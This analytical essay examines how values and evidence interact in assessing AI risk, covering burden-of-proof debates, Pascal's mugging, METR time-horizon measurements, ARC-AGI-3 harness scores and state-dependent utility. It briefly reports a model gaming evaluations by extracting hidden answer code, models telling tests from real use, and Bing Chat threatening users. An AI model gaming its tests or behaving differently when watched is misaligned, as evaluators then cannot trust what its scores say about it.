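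Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) often write like this in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For example, they call it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Hardly anything could prove this wrong, but it gives an official little help in deciding what to prepare for. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, a reply to another defender of value-free risk assessment, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The choice between a narrow, useful estimate and a wide, safe one is plausibly such a trade-off. Even if Betz is right that scientists can avoid this choice, an official who reads the wide estimate still has to decide which part of the range to act on.

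### Big bang, low bar

The idea behind the formula is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price (2024, *Big bang, low bar*) thinks people would reason better about AI if they had a slogan for this idea, like "correlation is not causation".

He borrows a comparison from Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting the innocent is worse. In each case, the burden of proof falls on whoever argues for the conclusion that would do more harm if it were wrong.

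Price believes that *Nature*'s editors ignored this when their 2023 editorial compared talk of existential risk to a magician's trick for distracting attention. He argues that the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the danger with such certainty, though he doesn't claim that it is real. He accepts that leading researchers disagree, but he thinks those who want to dismiss the danger need a far stronger case, because their mistake would do far more harm.

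Price uses examples from transport to suggest how low the bar should be. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 and killed seven people, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Airlines are much safer, with about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, which Price rounds to one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could kill everyone.

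If *M* is 8 billion deaths, a bar of one in 10 million implies that a false alarm is about as bad as 800 deaths. That bar might be reasonable for a programme of research or inspections, but it is too low for a permanent halt to AI development if the halt would also prevent cures for diseases that kill millions. It is also unclear what corresponds to a flight, because a limit of one in 10 million could apply to each new model, each year or the whole future of AI, and these would be very different standards. Price's principle is therefore more convincing as a reason to study the danger than as a reason for any particular restriction. Price himself makes the modest recommendation that the people who study short-term and long-term risks should work together.

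### When the probabilities are guesses

Price admits that probabilities of AI catastrophe are imprecise and contested. He replies that the probabilities in the *Challenger* case were also imprecise and contested, though less so, and that decision-makers have to use rough estimates when doing nothing is one of the options. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, disagree when the decision-maker is a government. They accept that a 10% risk of extinction over a few decades would obviously make the problem a top priority for society, and that even a 1% risk would have drastic implications. But they object that nobody can justify any of these numbers.

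Forecasters can base a probability on similar past cases, as car insurers do with accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. We cannot infer from the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters can also use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids using thousands of observed small impacts and the physics that relates size to frequency. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do.

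This leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave at least 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave a figure close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why we can't judge forecasters of rare events by their past forecasts, as we usually would. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, while another knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second forecaster will overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Yet showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under a different rule. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates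 of AI risk tend to be too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make such forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion also depends on a political principle. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the free release of AI models would have to justify the ban to the people who lose by it, and "some experts feel that the risk is 10%" would not be enough. So they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Price puts it on those who want to dismiss the danger, to avoid the enormous harm of missing a real one. Better evidence about AI might satisfy both sides, but it could not show whether missing a real danger is worse than letting governments use power without good grounds.

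One can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's principle and still doubt the conclusion they draw from it. A government that permits a dangerous technology also imposes a risk, and the people exposed to that risk could reasonably reject the belief that the technology is safe. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own confident claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know that restrictions would increase it.

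They recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The formula shows why such policies can exist. In the invented table, the reporting rule has a bar of 0.1%, so it passes at both groups' median estimates, even though one is about eight times the other. A complete halt, with a bar of 50%, fails at both. The disagreement about probabilities matters most for measures between these two. Even the reporting rule fails for a forecaster whose estimate is close to zero, unless it has other benefits, such as reducing harms that AI already causes.

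### Unknown odds

Some people prefer not to act on unreliable probabilities even when they have a best guess. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. The first contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain both choices, because it would have to make red and black each less than 50% likely. Economists call this avoidance of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

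Ambiguity aversion can favour work on present harms. An official who dislikes uncertainty about whether prevention works may prefer a grant that will certainly help 1,000 people to one whose effect on a future risk nobody can estimate, even if her best guess is that the second grant would do more good. But ambiguity aversion can also favour prevention, since an official who dislikes uncertainty about the danger itself may not want to leave the public exposed to an unknown chance of catastrophe.

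An extreme version is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With *F* = 1 and *M* = 999, this rule always requires precautions, however weak the evidence. Jeffrey objected that anyone who follows it acts as if nature were a malevolent opponent, though he thought such caution was sometimes appropriate. The rule also doesn't settle what to do if the precautions could themselves cause a catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI might.

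Philosophers and economists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is irrational. Either way, two people who have the same evidence about AI and care equally about present and future victims could still rank the problems differently because one person is more averse to unknown odds.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

An awkward consequence of the formula is that the bar approaches zero as *M* grows, so even a flimsy suspicion of a large enough harm would justify acting. The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

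Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about counting every human life that extinction would prevent. This makes *M* so large that existential risk would always have to be everyone's top priority, just as under Pascal's wager people should believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists.

Price thinks this is a reasonable worry, and says that any practical response must rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. But he considers the objection irrelevant to AI at present, because the probabilities experts claim are far from tiny. That is a good reply if we can trust those probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that we can.

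It also leaves a difficulty for anyone deciding about one project at a time, because even if a danger is probable, a single grant may have only a tiny chance of preventing it. But people often act sensibly on such chances. Wearing a seat belt on a short drive is very unlikely to save anyone's life, but we know that it sometimes does and roughly how often, whereas Pascal has no such knowledge about muggers who promise fortunes.

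Someone who wants to keep the formula but resist the mugger could instead count only people now alive, which limits *M* to about 8 billion deaths. The bar might then be very low, but nobody could lower it further by imagining larger populations. She could also ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but a large risk can consist of many small ones. If humanity faced a one-in-a-million risk of extinction every day, ignoring each day's risk would mean ignoring a chance of about 3.6% over a century. Both options are partly value judgements, because the first restricts whose deaths and lost lives count, and the second treats some real chances of harm as zero.

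### Waiting for evidence or making rules to produce it

In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, published an online article calling for "science- and evidence-based AI policy". Casper and colleagues quote its central condition, that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers adopt highly committal policies. This condition agrees with the formula, because a policy that is costly and hard to reverse has a high *F*.

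Casper and colleagues worry about extending this standard to every kind of regulation. They give several reasons why the available evidence may understate some harms. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers find it easier to measure openly hostile statements about a group than subtle bias, so a present harm can also look smaller than it is. And a good record can create false confidence, as nine successful launches did before the *Challenger* disaster.

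Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies demanded more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, who had helped British American Tobacco do this as its head of research, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". These examples show that people can misuse demands for evidence, but not how often such demands are unreasonable, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would also include false alarms, where waiting for evidence prevented a serious mistake.

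They also object that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong, just as the motives of technology companies do not show that existential risk is imaginary.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 goals for process rules, including registering powerful models, having outsiders assess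 them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

In the formula, process rules usually have a low *F*. How low is an empirical question, and Casper and colleagues may be too quick to call the downside of registration practically negligible, since they count only unnecessary paperwork. They also address the worry that such rules could lead to stricter ones, arguing that this would happen because the information had persuaded policymakers. By 2025 the two groups' practical proposals were similar. Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors, again including Narayanan, recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and protect outsiders who test AI models in good faith.

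Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. These are *F* and *M* again, except that *M* may grow while officials wait.

Bengio and colleagues also report that safety tests have become less reliable, partly because AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Less reliable tests make a lack of evidence less reassuring. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then runs a test that never raises a false alarm and finds nothing. If the test would detect the ability nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would detect the ability only three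 times out of ten, the chance is still about 7%, although the developer could just as truthfully say that it has no evidence of danger.

In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out this kind of help. They acted without proof that the danger was real, presumably because the safeguards would do little harm compared with an attack. The same test results would have been a much weaker argument for never releasing the models.

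Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they leave this weighing of consequences to governments, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to do. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor belong to the writing group, and Narayanan is a senior adviser. People who disagree about how much evidence a policy needs could therefore work on a common account of the evidence, though the published text does not necessarily represent the views of each. The contributors still had to choose which risks to assess. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 edition leaves these out, partly because other bodies are assessing them, and concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. Rudner did not base his argument on such choices, but they affect which harms will have good evidence behind them when officials next set priorities.

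## Value judgements inside claims about capability

Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement when they decide to accept a hypothesis. Another objection concerns the wording of the hypothesis. If "harm", "safe" and "dangerous" are partly evaluative, a forecast that uses them isn't purely empirical, and nobody can settle it without making value judgements.

### Thick concepts and mixed claims

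Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is the usual example. Calling a teacher cruel describes how he treats his pupils and condemns it, whereas "wrong" condemns without describing much. "Safe" is thick too. A safe system rarely injures people, but calling it safe also implies that the remaining danger is acceptable. People disagree about which dangers the word covers. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), groups that mainly fear existential risk have nearly monopolised the term "AI safety". Yet a tenant rejected by faulty screening software might reasonably call that software unsafe.

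Hilary Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) uses thick concepts, such as cruelty, to argue that facts and values are entangled. Evidence can support or undermine a historian's causal claim that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions, even though "cruelties" is a moral term. Some philosophers reply that we can split "cruel" into a neutral description and an expression of disapproval. Putnam answered that nobody can state the neutral part. "Causing great suffering" is the wrong description, because surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics without being cruel. A person can also be cruel without causing obvious pain, for example by luring a gifted young woman into a life that wastes her talent. One has to understand what people object to in cruelty to see which new cases the word covers.

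Putnam thought it was useful for some purposes to distinguish facts from values, but he rejected the stronger idea that every meaningful statement is either factual or a value judgement.

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a claim mixed if it is empirical but contains a term whose definition or measurement presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is mixed, because a researcher has to decide whether well-being consists in pleasure, getting what one wants or something else before she can measure it. The value judgement is part of what the claim means, so it would remain even with perfect evidence and no inductive risk. Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making such claims, but to state the value judgements openly, check whether people dispute them and, where they do, consult the people whom the research concerns.

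The claim that "AI will do more harm in 2035 than it does today" combines a prediction with a value judgement. Two people could predict the same events and still disagree about the claim if only one of them counts it as a harm when lonely people come to prefer chatbots to friends. Claims about what AI systems can do seem less open to this kind of disagreement, since "can" doesn't express approval or disapproval. Two disputed measurements from 2026 show how far that is true.

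### Scoring a model that cheats

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which expresses an AI model's ability in terms of human working time. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, the nonprofit that publishes these figures, explains that it estimates how long a human expert takes on each task and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes an expert two hours.

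Models fail more often on longer tasks, so requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. If *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the time a person needs and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*k*

When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1 to 1, or 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports a METR estimate of the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which makes *k* about 0.8. The same curve would give a horizon of less than 4 minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%, though the data provide little evidence about the curve at such high success rates.

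All these figures describe the same model. Which one someone needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. A programmer who checks every result may accept 50%, but a hospital would not. For tracking progress from one model to the next, 50% is mostly a convention, and another fixed percentage would work nearly as well.

A harder choice came up when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

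| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

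"Cheating" usually implies wrongdoing, but one can apply METR's definition without thinking that a computer program did anything wrong. The right choice among the three rules depends on what one wants to know, so it isn't a moral choice either, though values enter when people decide which question to ask. If the question is whether Sol can do a week of programming, a stolen answer should not count as a success, because stealing it may take much less skill than doing the task. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, even though it looks like the neutral option. For someone worried about AI systems breaking into computers, the same attempts are evidence of a relevant skill.

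Other choices are more plainly technical. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the tasks at which human testers failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, while their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such choices therefore affect estimates of how long a task a model can do today more than estimates of how fast AI is improving on these tasks.

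Even the speed of AI progress depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time people need goes from 2 minutes to 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026, *General capability*) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as Celsius does for temperature, so nobody can say how much better one model is than another. If he is right, "AI is improving exponentially" is true of the time horizon but may not be true of capability itself. This is a serious problem for forecasters, but it has nothing to do with anyone's moral views.

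METR published new results in November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This is a mixed claim because it includes the staff's value judgement about how much a test would teach them. That judgement is scientific rather than moral, but no computer can check it and experts elsewhere might disagree.

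Value judgements also enter when testers compare AI with employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute. None of them met what Epoch calls its employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. As tests come closer to ordinary professional work, more of the scoring consists of somebody's judgement about whether the work is good.

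### One model, two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI model into unfamiliar games, where it must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score came from the Standard harness, with which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

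ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives a practical reason for reporting both scores. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, so it suits comparisons between them. The other harness shows how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it, which is more useful for finding out the most that Astra can do. Neither reason is a moral one. Companies have an interest in which figure people remember, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted 99.9%. But that interest is not evidence that the figure is wrong.

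Many reports mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history greatly improved Sol's results, so part of the apparent leap came from the harness. Anyone could find this mistake, whatever they thought about the importance of present or future harms.

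### Words that carry more value

A high test score does not establish the claims that matter most in the dispute. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at Astra's launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might look back on it as the moment when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. The two organisations also define the term differently: ARC Prize means a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, while OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

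The second definition leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. A system could satisfy it while being useless at raising a child or keeping a friendship, so using it to measure general intelligence implies a view about which abilities matter. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argued that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values, which people often present as technical choices. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and a larger group, including Margaret Mitchell, warned that the term creates an illusion of consensus and asked researchers to name specific goals instead. Naming specifics would help forecasters too, since two people who expect the same machines in the same years may give different dates for AGI because they define it differently.

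Calling a capability "dangerous" involves predicting what people or AI systems will do with it and judging how much damage is too much. The ability to find software flaws, for instance, helps both criminals who exploit them and engineers who repair them. Developers often define dangerous capabilities using thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for the ability to improve AI. Whether a model meets a threshold can be an empirical question if the company has defined the threshold precisely. Choosing the threshold is a value judgement because it depends on which harms the company wants to prevent and what it will give up to prevent them.

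"Existential risk" is the most value-laden of the three. Bostrom's influential definition covers extinction and also the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". Suppose people lived contentedly for a million years with today's technology and never advanced beyond it. Bostrom would call this permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe, while other people might consider it a success. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected that the leading approach to existential risk ties the study of extinction to a moral outlook that few people share, in which a good future means enormous technological growth. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from which futures are worth having.

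Their proposal would make some forecasts easier to compare. "No humans will be alive in 2100" is true or false whatever anyone thinks of technological growth. But the proposal would also leave out outcomes that many people fear, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. To include them, a forecaster would have to say which features of a society make it count as such an outcome.

### AGI as a fixed premise

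AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, sees a problem beyond definitions. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that talk of AGI turns a speculative possibility into "the given assumption". Policymakers then treat AGI as a constraint on their other choices instead of an outcome they could promote or avoid. They ask how to align superintelligence with human values and stop asking what kinds of AI people want and who should build them.

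The arrival of AGI, unlike an eclipse, depends partly on laws and investment, so the claim "AGI will probably exist by 2035" contains an unstated assumption about policy. Forecasters can remove it by giving two probabilities, one assuming that governments restrict developers and another assuming that they don't.

The charge fits some targets better than others. Loi and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's claim that business can go on as usual only if current trends "effectively grind to a halt". This claim is conditional and leaves open whether people should halt the trends. Many people who fear AGI plainly don't regard it as inevitable, since the signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted to delay the systems that might lead to it.

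Loi and colleagues also argue that a focus on preventing extinction draws attention away from harms that are harder to count, yet seems neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. They call this an "illusion of neutrality". Calculations of expected benefit can include trillions of future lives but have no obvious place for dignity or rights, so using them favours some moral views without arguing for them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents such a calculation as value-free, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely or that worrying about it depends on the calculation.

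Their text also mixes facts and values. Their definition of AGI includes an instruction not to treat such systems as inevitable. They also call the path from human rights violations through weakened democracy to the collapse of civilisation "comparably plausible" to catastrophe from misaligned AI. That is a claim about probability, but they give no estimate for either path. They do say that their suspicion of bias against such complicated paths needs empirical research, and they accept that long-term risks are serious and that future people matter.

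### What stating the definition achieves

Ernest Nagel gave the classic reply to arguments from entanglement in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He distinguished judgements that characterise something from judgements that appraise it. A physiologist who says that an animal is anaemic is judging how far its blood meets a standard for anaemia. She can make this diagnosis whether or not she thinks anaemia is bad for the animal, and someone who disagreed with her about animal welfare could confirm it with the same blood sample.

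The reply works well for the measurements of 2026. Sol's estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, and both statements are true. A campaigner against biased software and a researcher who fears extinction might choose to quote different figures, but their values don't change the figures. The same is true of Astra's two scores, and of AGI once people agree to test for a particular list of abilities and leave aside whether the list deserves the name.

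A forecaster needs a substitute for "harm" that others can check, such as the cut-off of a million deaths that Saeri and colleagues used for "catastrophic". Putnam would say that no neutral phrase means the same as "harm", and he may be right, but the substitute doesn't have to be a synonym. It lets people affirm or deny a forecast about AI without first agreeing on what is good, which is all that the logical separation of the two questions requires. Saeri and colleagues' other cut-off, damage to something like democracy that is comparable to a million deaths, doesn't meet this standard, because experts have to compare very different losses to apply it.

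A substitute measure leaves things out, as Alexandrova's example shows. An official wants to know about harm, but a count of deaths doesn't measure humiliation or lost homes. Somebody still has to judge whether the count is close enough to what she cares about. Writing down the definition makes that judgement easier to see and dispute, but doesn't remove it.

People also need to see the data to check a result. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot check the claim, whatever their values and however well METR defined its terms.

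Nagel's reply also leaves open what to measure. METR concentrated on Sol's capabilities because it considers them the main limit on catastrophic loss of control in current models. Buolamwini and Gebru reported errors in face classification by skin type and gender because they cared about who suffered from them, and a single average would have hidden the difference. Both sets of figures are empirical, but concern about a particular harm determined what the researchers measured. Convenience also affects this choice. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that testers favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, so the messier parts of real work go unmeasured.

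Funding strengthens these effects. Loi and colleagues note that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They give no comparable total for research on present harms, so the figure doesn't show how unequal the funding is. But if nobody funds a count of the people wrongly denied homes because of screening software, an official comparing risks will have no number for them and may assume that few people are affected.

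## Why a person's priorities do not reveal their beliefs

We couldn't tell from an official's budget which forecast she believes, even if forecasters agreed on what counts as a catastrophe and published all their data. If she spends most of her budget on preventing an AI catastrophe, she may think one is likely, or she may think it is unlikely but care a great deal about it.

Even a complete record of someone's choices is consistent with very different beliefs, unless we already know something about her values. Learning how she insures her house, how she votes and which bets she accepts would therefore not be enough on its own to tell us what she believes.

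### Two officials who always choose alike

Expected-utility theory generalises the calculations in the earlier budget example. In the theory, a person considers each possible state of the world, such as catastrophe or no catastrophe, and multiplies its probability by how much she would value an option's outcome in that state. She adds up the results for each option and picks the one with the highest total. A probability therefore affects her choice only through its product with a value.

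The statistician Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that if someone's choices meet certain conditions, we can describe her as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. These probabilities are unique only if we assume that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. Under that assumption, we can work out her beliefs from her bets. If she would rather win $100 when it rains than when it stays dry, she presumably thinks rain more likely. But a farmer whose crops fail in dry weather might prefer to win when it stays dry, even if she thinks rain more likely, because she would need the money more. Economists call utility like hers state-dependent.

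A catastrophe makes this assumption hard to believe, since a week's supply of food is worth far more after society has collapsed. Imagine two officials who give different weights to the same benefit in different states:

| | Probability of catastrophe | Weight of a benefit if it happens | Weight of a benefit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Second official | 50% | 2 | 1.98 |

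Let *C* be the benefit an option brings if the catastrophe happens, and *N* the benefit if it doesn't. The option's expected value is

- for the first official, 0.01 × 100 × *C* + 0.99 × 1 × *N* = *C* + 0.99*N*
- for the second official, 0.5 × 2 × *C* + 0.5 × 1.98 × *N* = *C* + 0.99*N*

The officials will therefore make the same choice every time, although one thinks catastrophe is fifty times as likely as the other does. Someone using Savage's method would assume equal weights and infer that both put the probability at 1 / 1.99, or about 50.3%. That is nearly right for the second official but about fifty times too high for the first.

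Baccelli (2015) argues in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that decision theorists rarely recognise how little choices reveal about beliefs, though Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane had discussed the problem in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). According to Baccelli, even when a person's choices meet all of Savage's conditions, we can safely conclude only that she gives a probability above zero to any state in which she cares what she gets. If an official stores food for use after a catastrophe, we can infer that she thinks the catastrophe is possible, but not how likely she thinks it is.

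### The surgeon's bets

Baccelli discusses a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith may be a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife wants his opinion of her chances. A decision theorist tries to discover his opinion by offering him bets on the result.

Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving. If he would enjoy everything half as much without her, money would be worth half as much to him after her death, so he will bet as if he thought she had a two-in-three chance. If nothing would matter to him without her, he will never stake money on her death, just as if he thought it impossible. In both cases his choices meet all of Savage's conditions, so an observer has no sign that the probability inferred from his bets differs from the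 one he believes.

Other reactions do show up in his bets. If her death would make Mr Smith more cautious about money, his bets may be inconsistent across stakes. He might prefer to bet on her death when $9 is at stake, but on an event that requires her to survive and is only 10% likely when $100 is at stake. This breaks one of Savage's conditions, so the theorist at least learns not to trust the method.

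Nobody could spend the winnings from a bet on human extinction, so someone who thinks extinction is 30% likely and someone who thinks it is impossible will both refuse to buy a ticket that pays out if it happens.

Savage replied that such cases misdescribe the outcomes, and that we should treat "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" as different outcomes for Mr Smith. But Savage's method requires a person to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states. Mr Smith would therefore have to rank an impossible option, which gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails.

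Some theorists give up on separating beliefs from values and work only with the products of the two, which are enough to predict much of what people do. A lobbyist can use them to predict how the two officials will vote, but a scientist who wants to change the officials' minds needs to know their beliefs and values separately. A new study that puts the risk at 1% might greatly change the second official's budget, but it would only confirm what the first already believes.

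### Asking, betting and imagining

The simplest alternative is to ask people for their probabilities, as surveys of AI experts do. Economists have tended to infer beliefs from choices instead, because they want to know the beliefs people will act on. Stated probabilities may also be insincere. An official may give a high number to win funding, or a low one to avoid sounding hysterical. Some researchers encourage honesty by paying for accurate forecasts, but such a payment is a kind of bet, so state-dependent utility can distort the answers again.

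Another possibility is a bet that pays out before the catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried colleague $100 today, and she promises to pay back $300 in ten years if humanity still exists. If a dollar will be worth as much to her then as now, she should accept only if she thinks the probability of extinction is above two-thirds. However, she repays the money only if humanity survives, and she may expect AI to have made everyone much richer by then. If a dollar would then be worth half as much to her, she should accept at any probability above one-third. If it would be worth a quarter as much, she should accept even if she is certain that humanity will survive.

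Her refusal would be just as hard to interpret, because a bank might lend her $100 at a much lower interest rate, and she wouldn't have to repay the bank after extinction either.

Bets on earlier events avoid some of these difficulties. Two people could bet on whether an AI system will pass a particular test by 2028. Money should still be useful to both of them when the bet is settled, so the odds they accept are better evidence of what they expect. But these odds concern only when the capability will arrive, not whether it would lead to disaster. The bettors must also be unable to influence the result. Baccelli mentions an archer who wins $100 if he misses the target and so has a reason to miss. An engineer who bets against her own company's AI model would likewise have a reason to do her job badly.

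Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed also asking people what they would prefer in imaginary situations where the states have given probabilities. If a person accepts those probabilities, her answers depend only on her values. Told to imagine a 50% chance of catastrophe, the first official would give up 100 units of benefit in the ordinary world for one unit in the catastrophe, while the second would give up only about one. Once we know their weights, we can divide the products by them to get the probabilities, which are 1.00 / 100 = 1% for the first official and 1.00 / 2 = 50% for the second.

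This works only if the officials reason from the figure we give them. Baccelli reports a proof that answers based on one imagined set of probabilities are not enough to identify beliefs uniquely. A stronger version of the method also asks Mr Smith to compare "$100 and the operation has succeeded" with "$0 and the operation has failed". Nobody could offer him that choice, because it would let him decide whether his wife lives. So we have to take his word for what he prefers, which is what economists hoped to avoid by studying choices.

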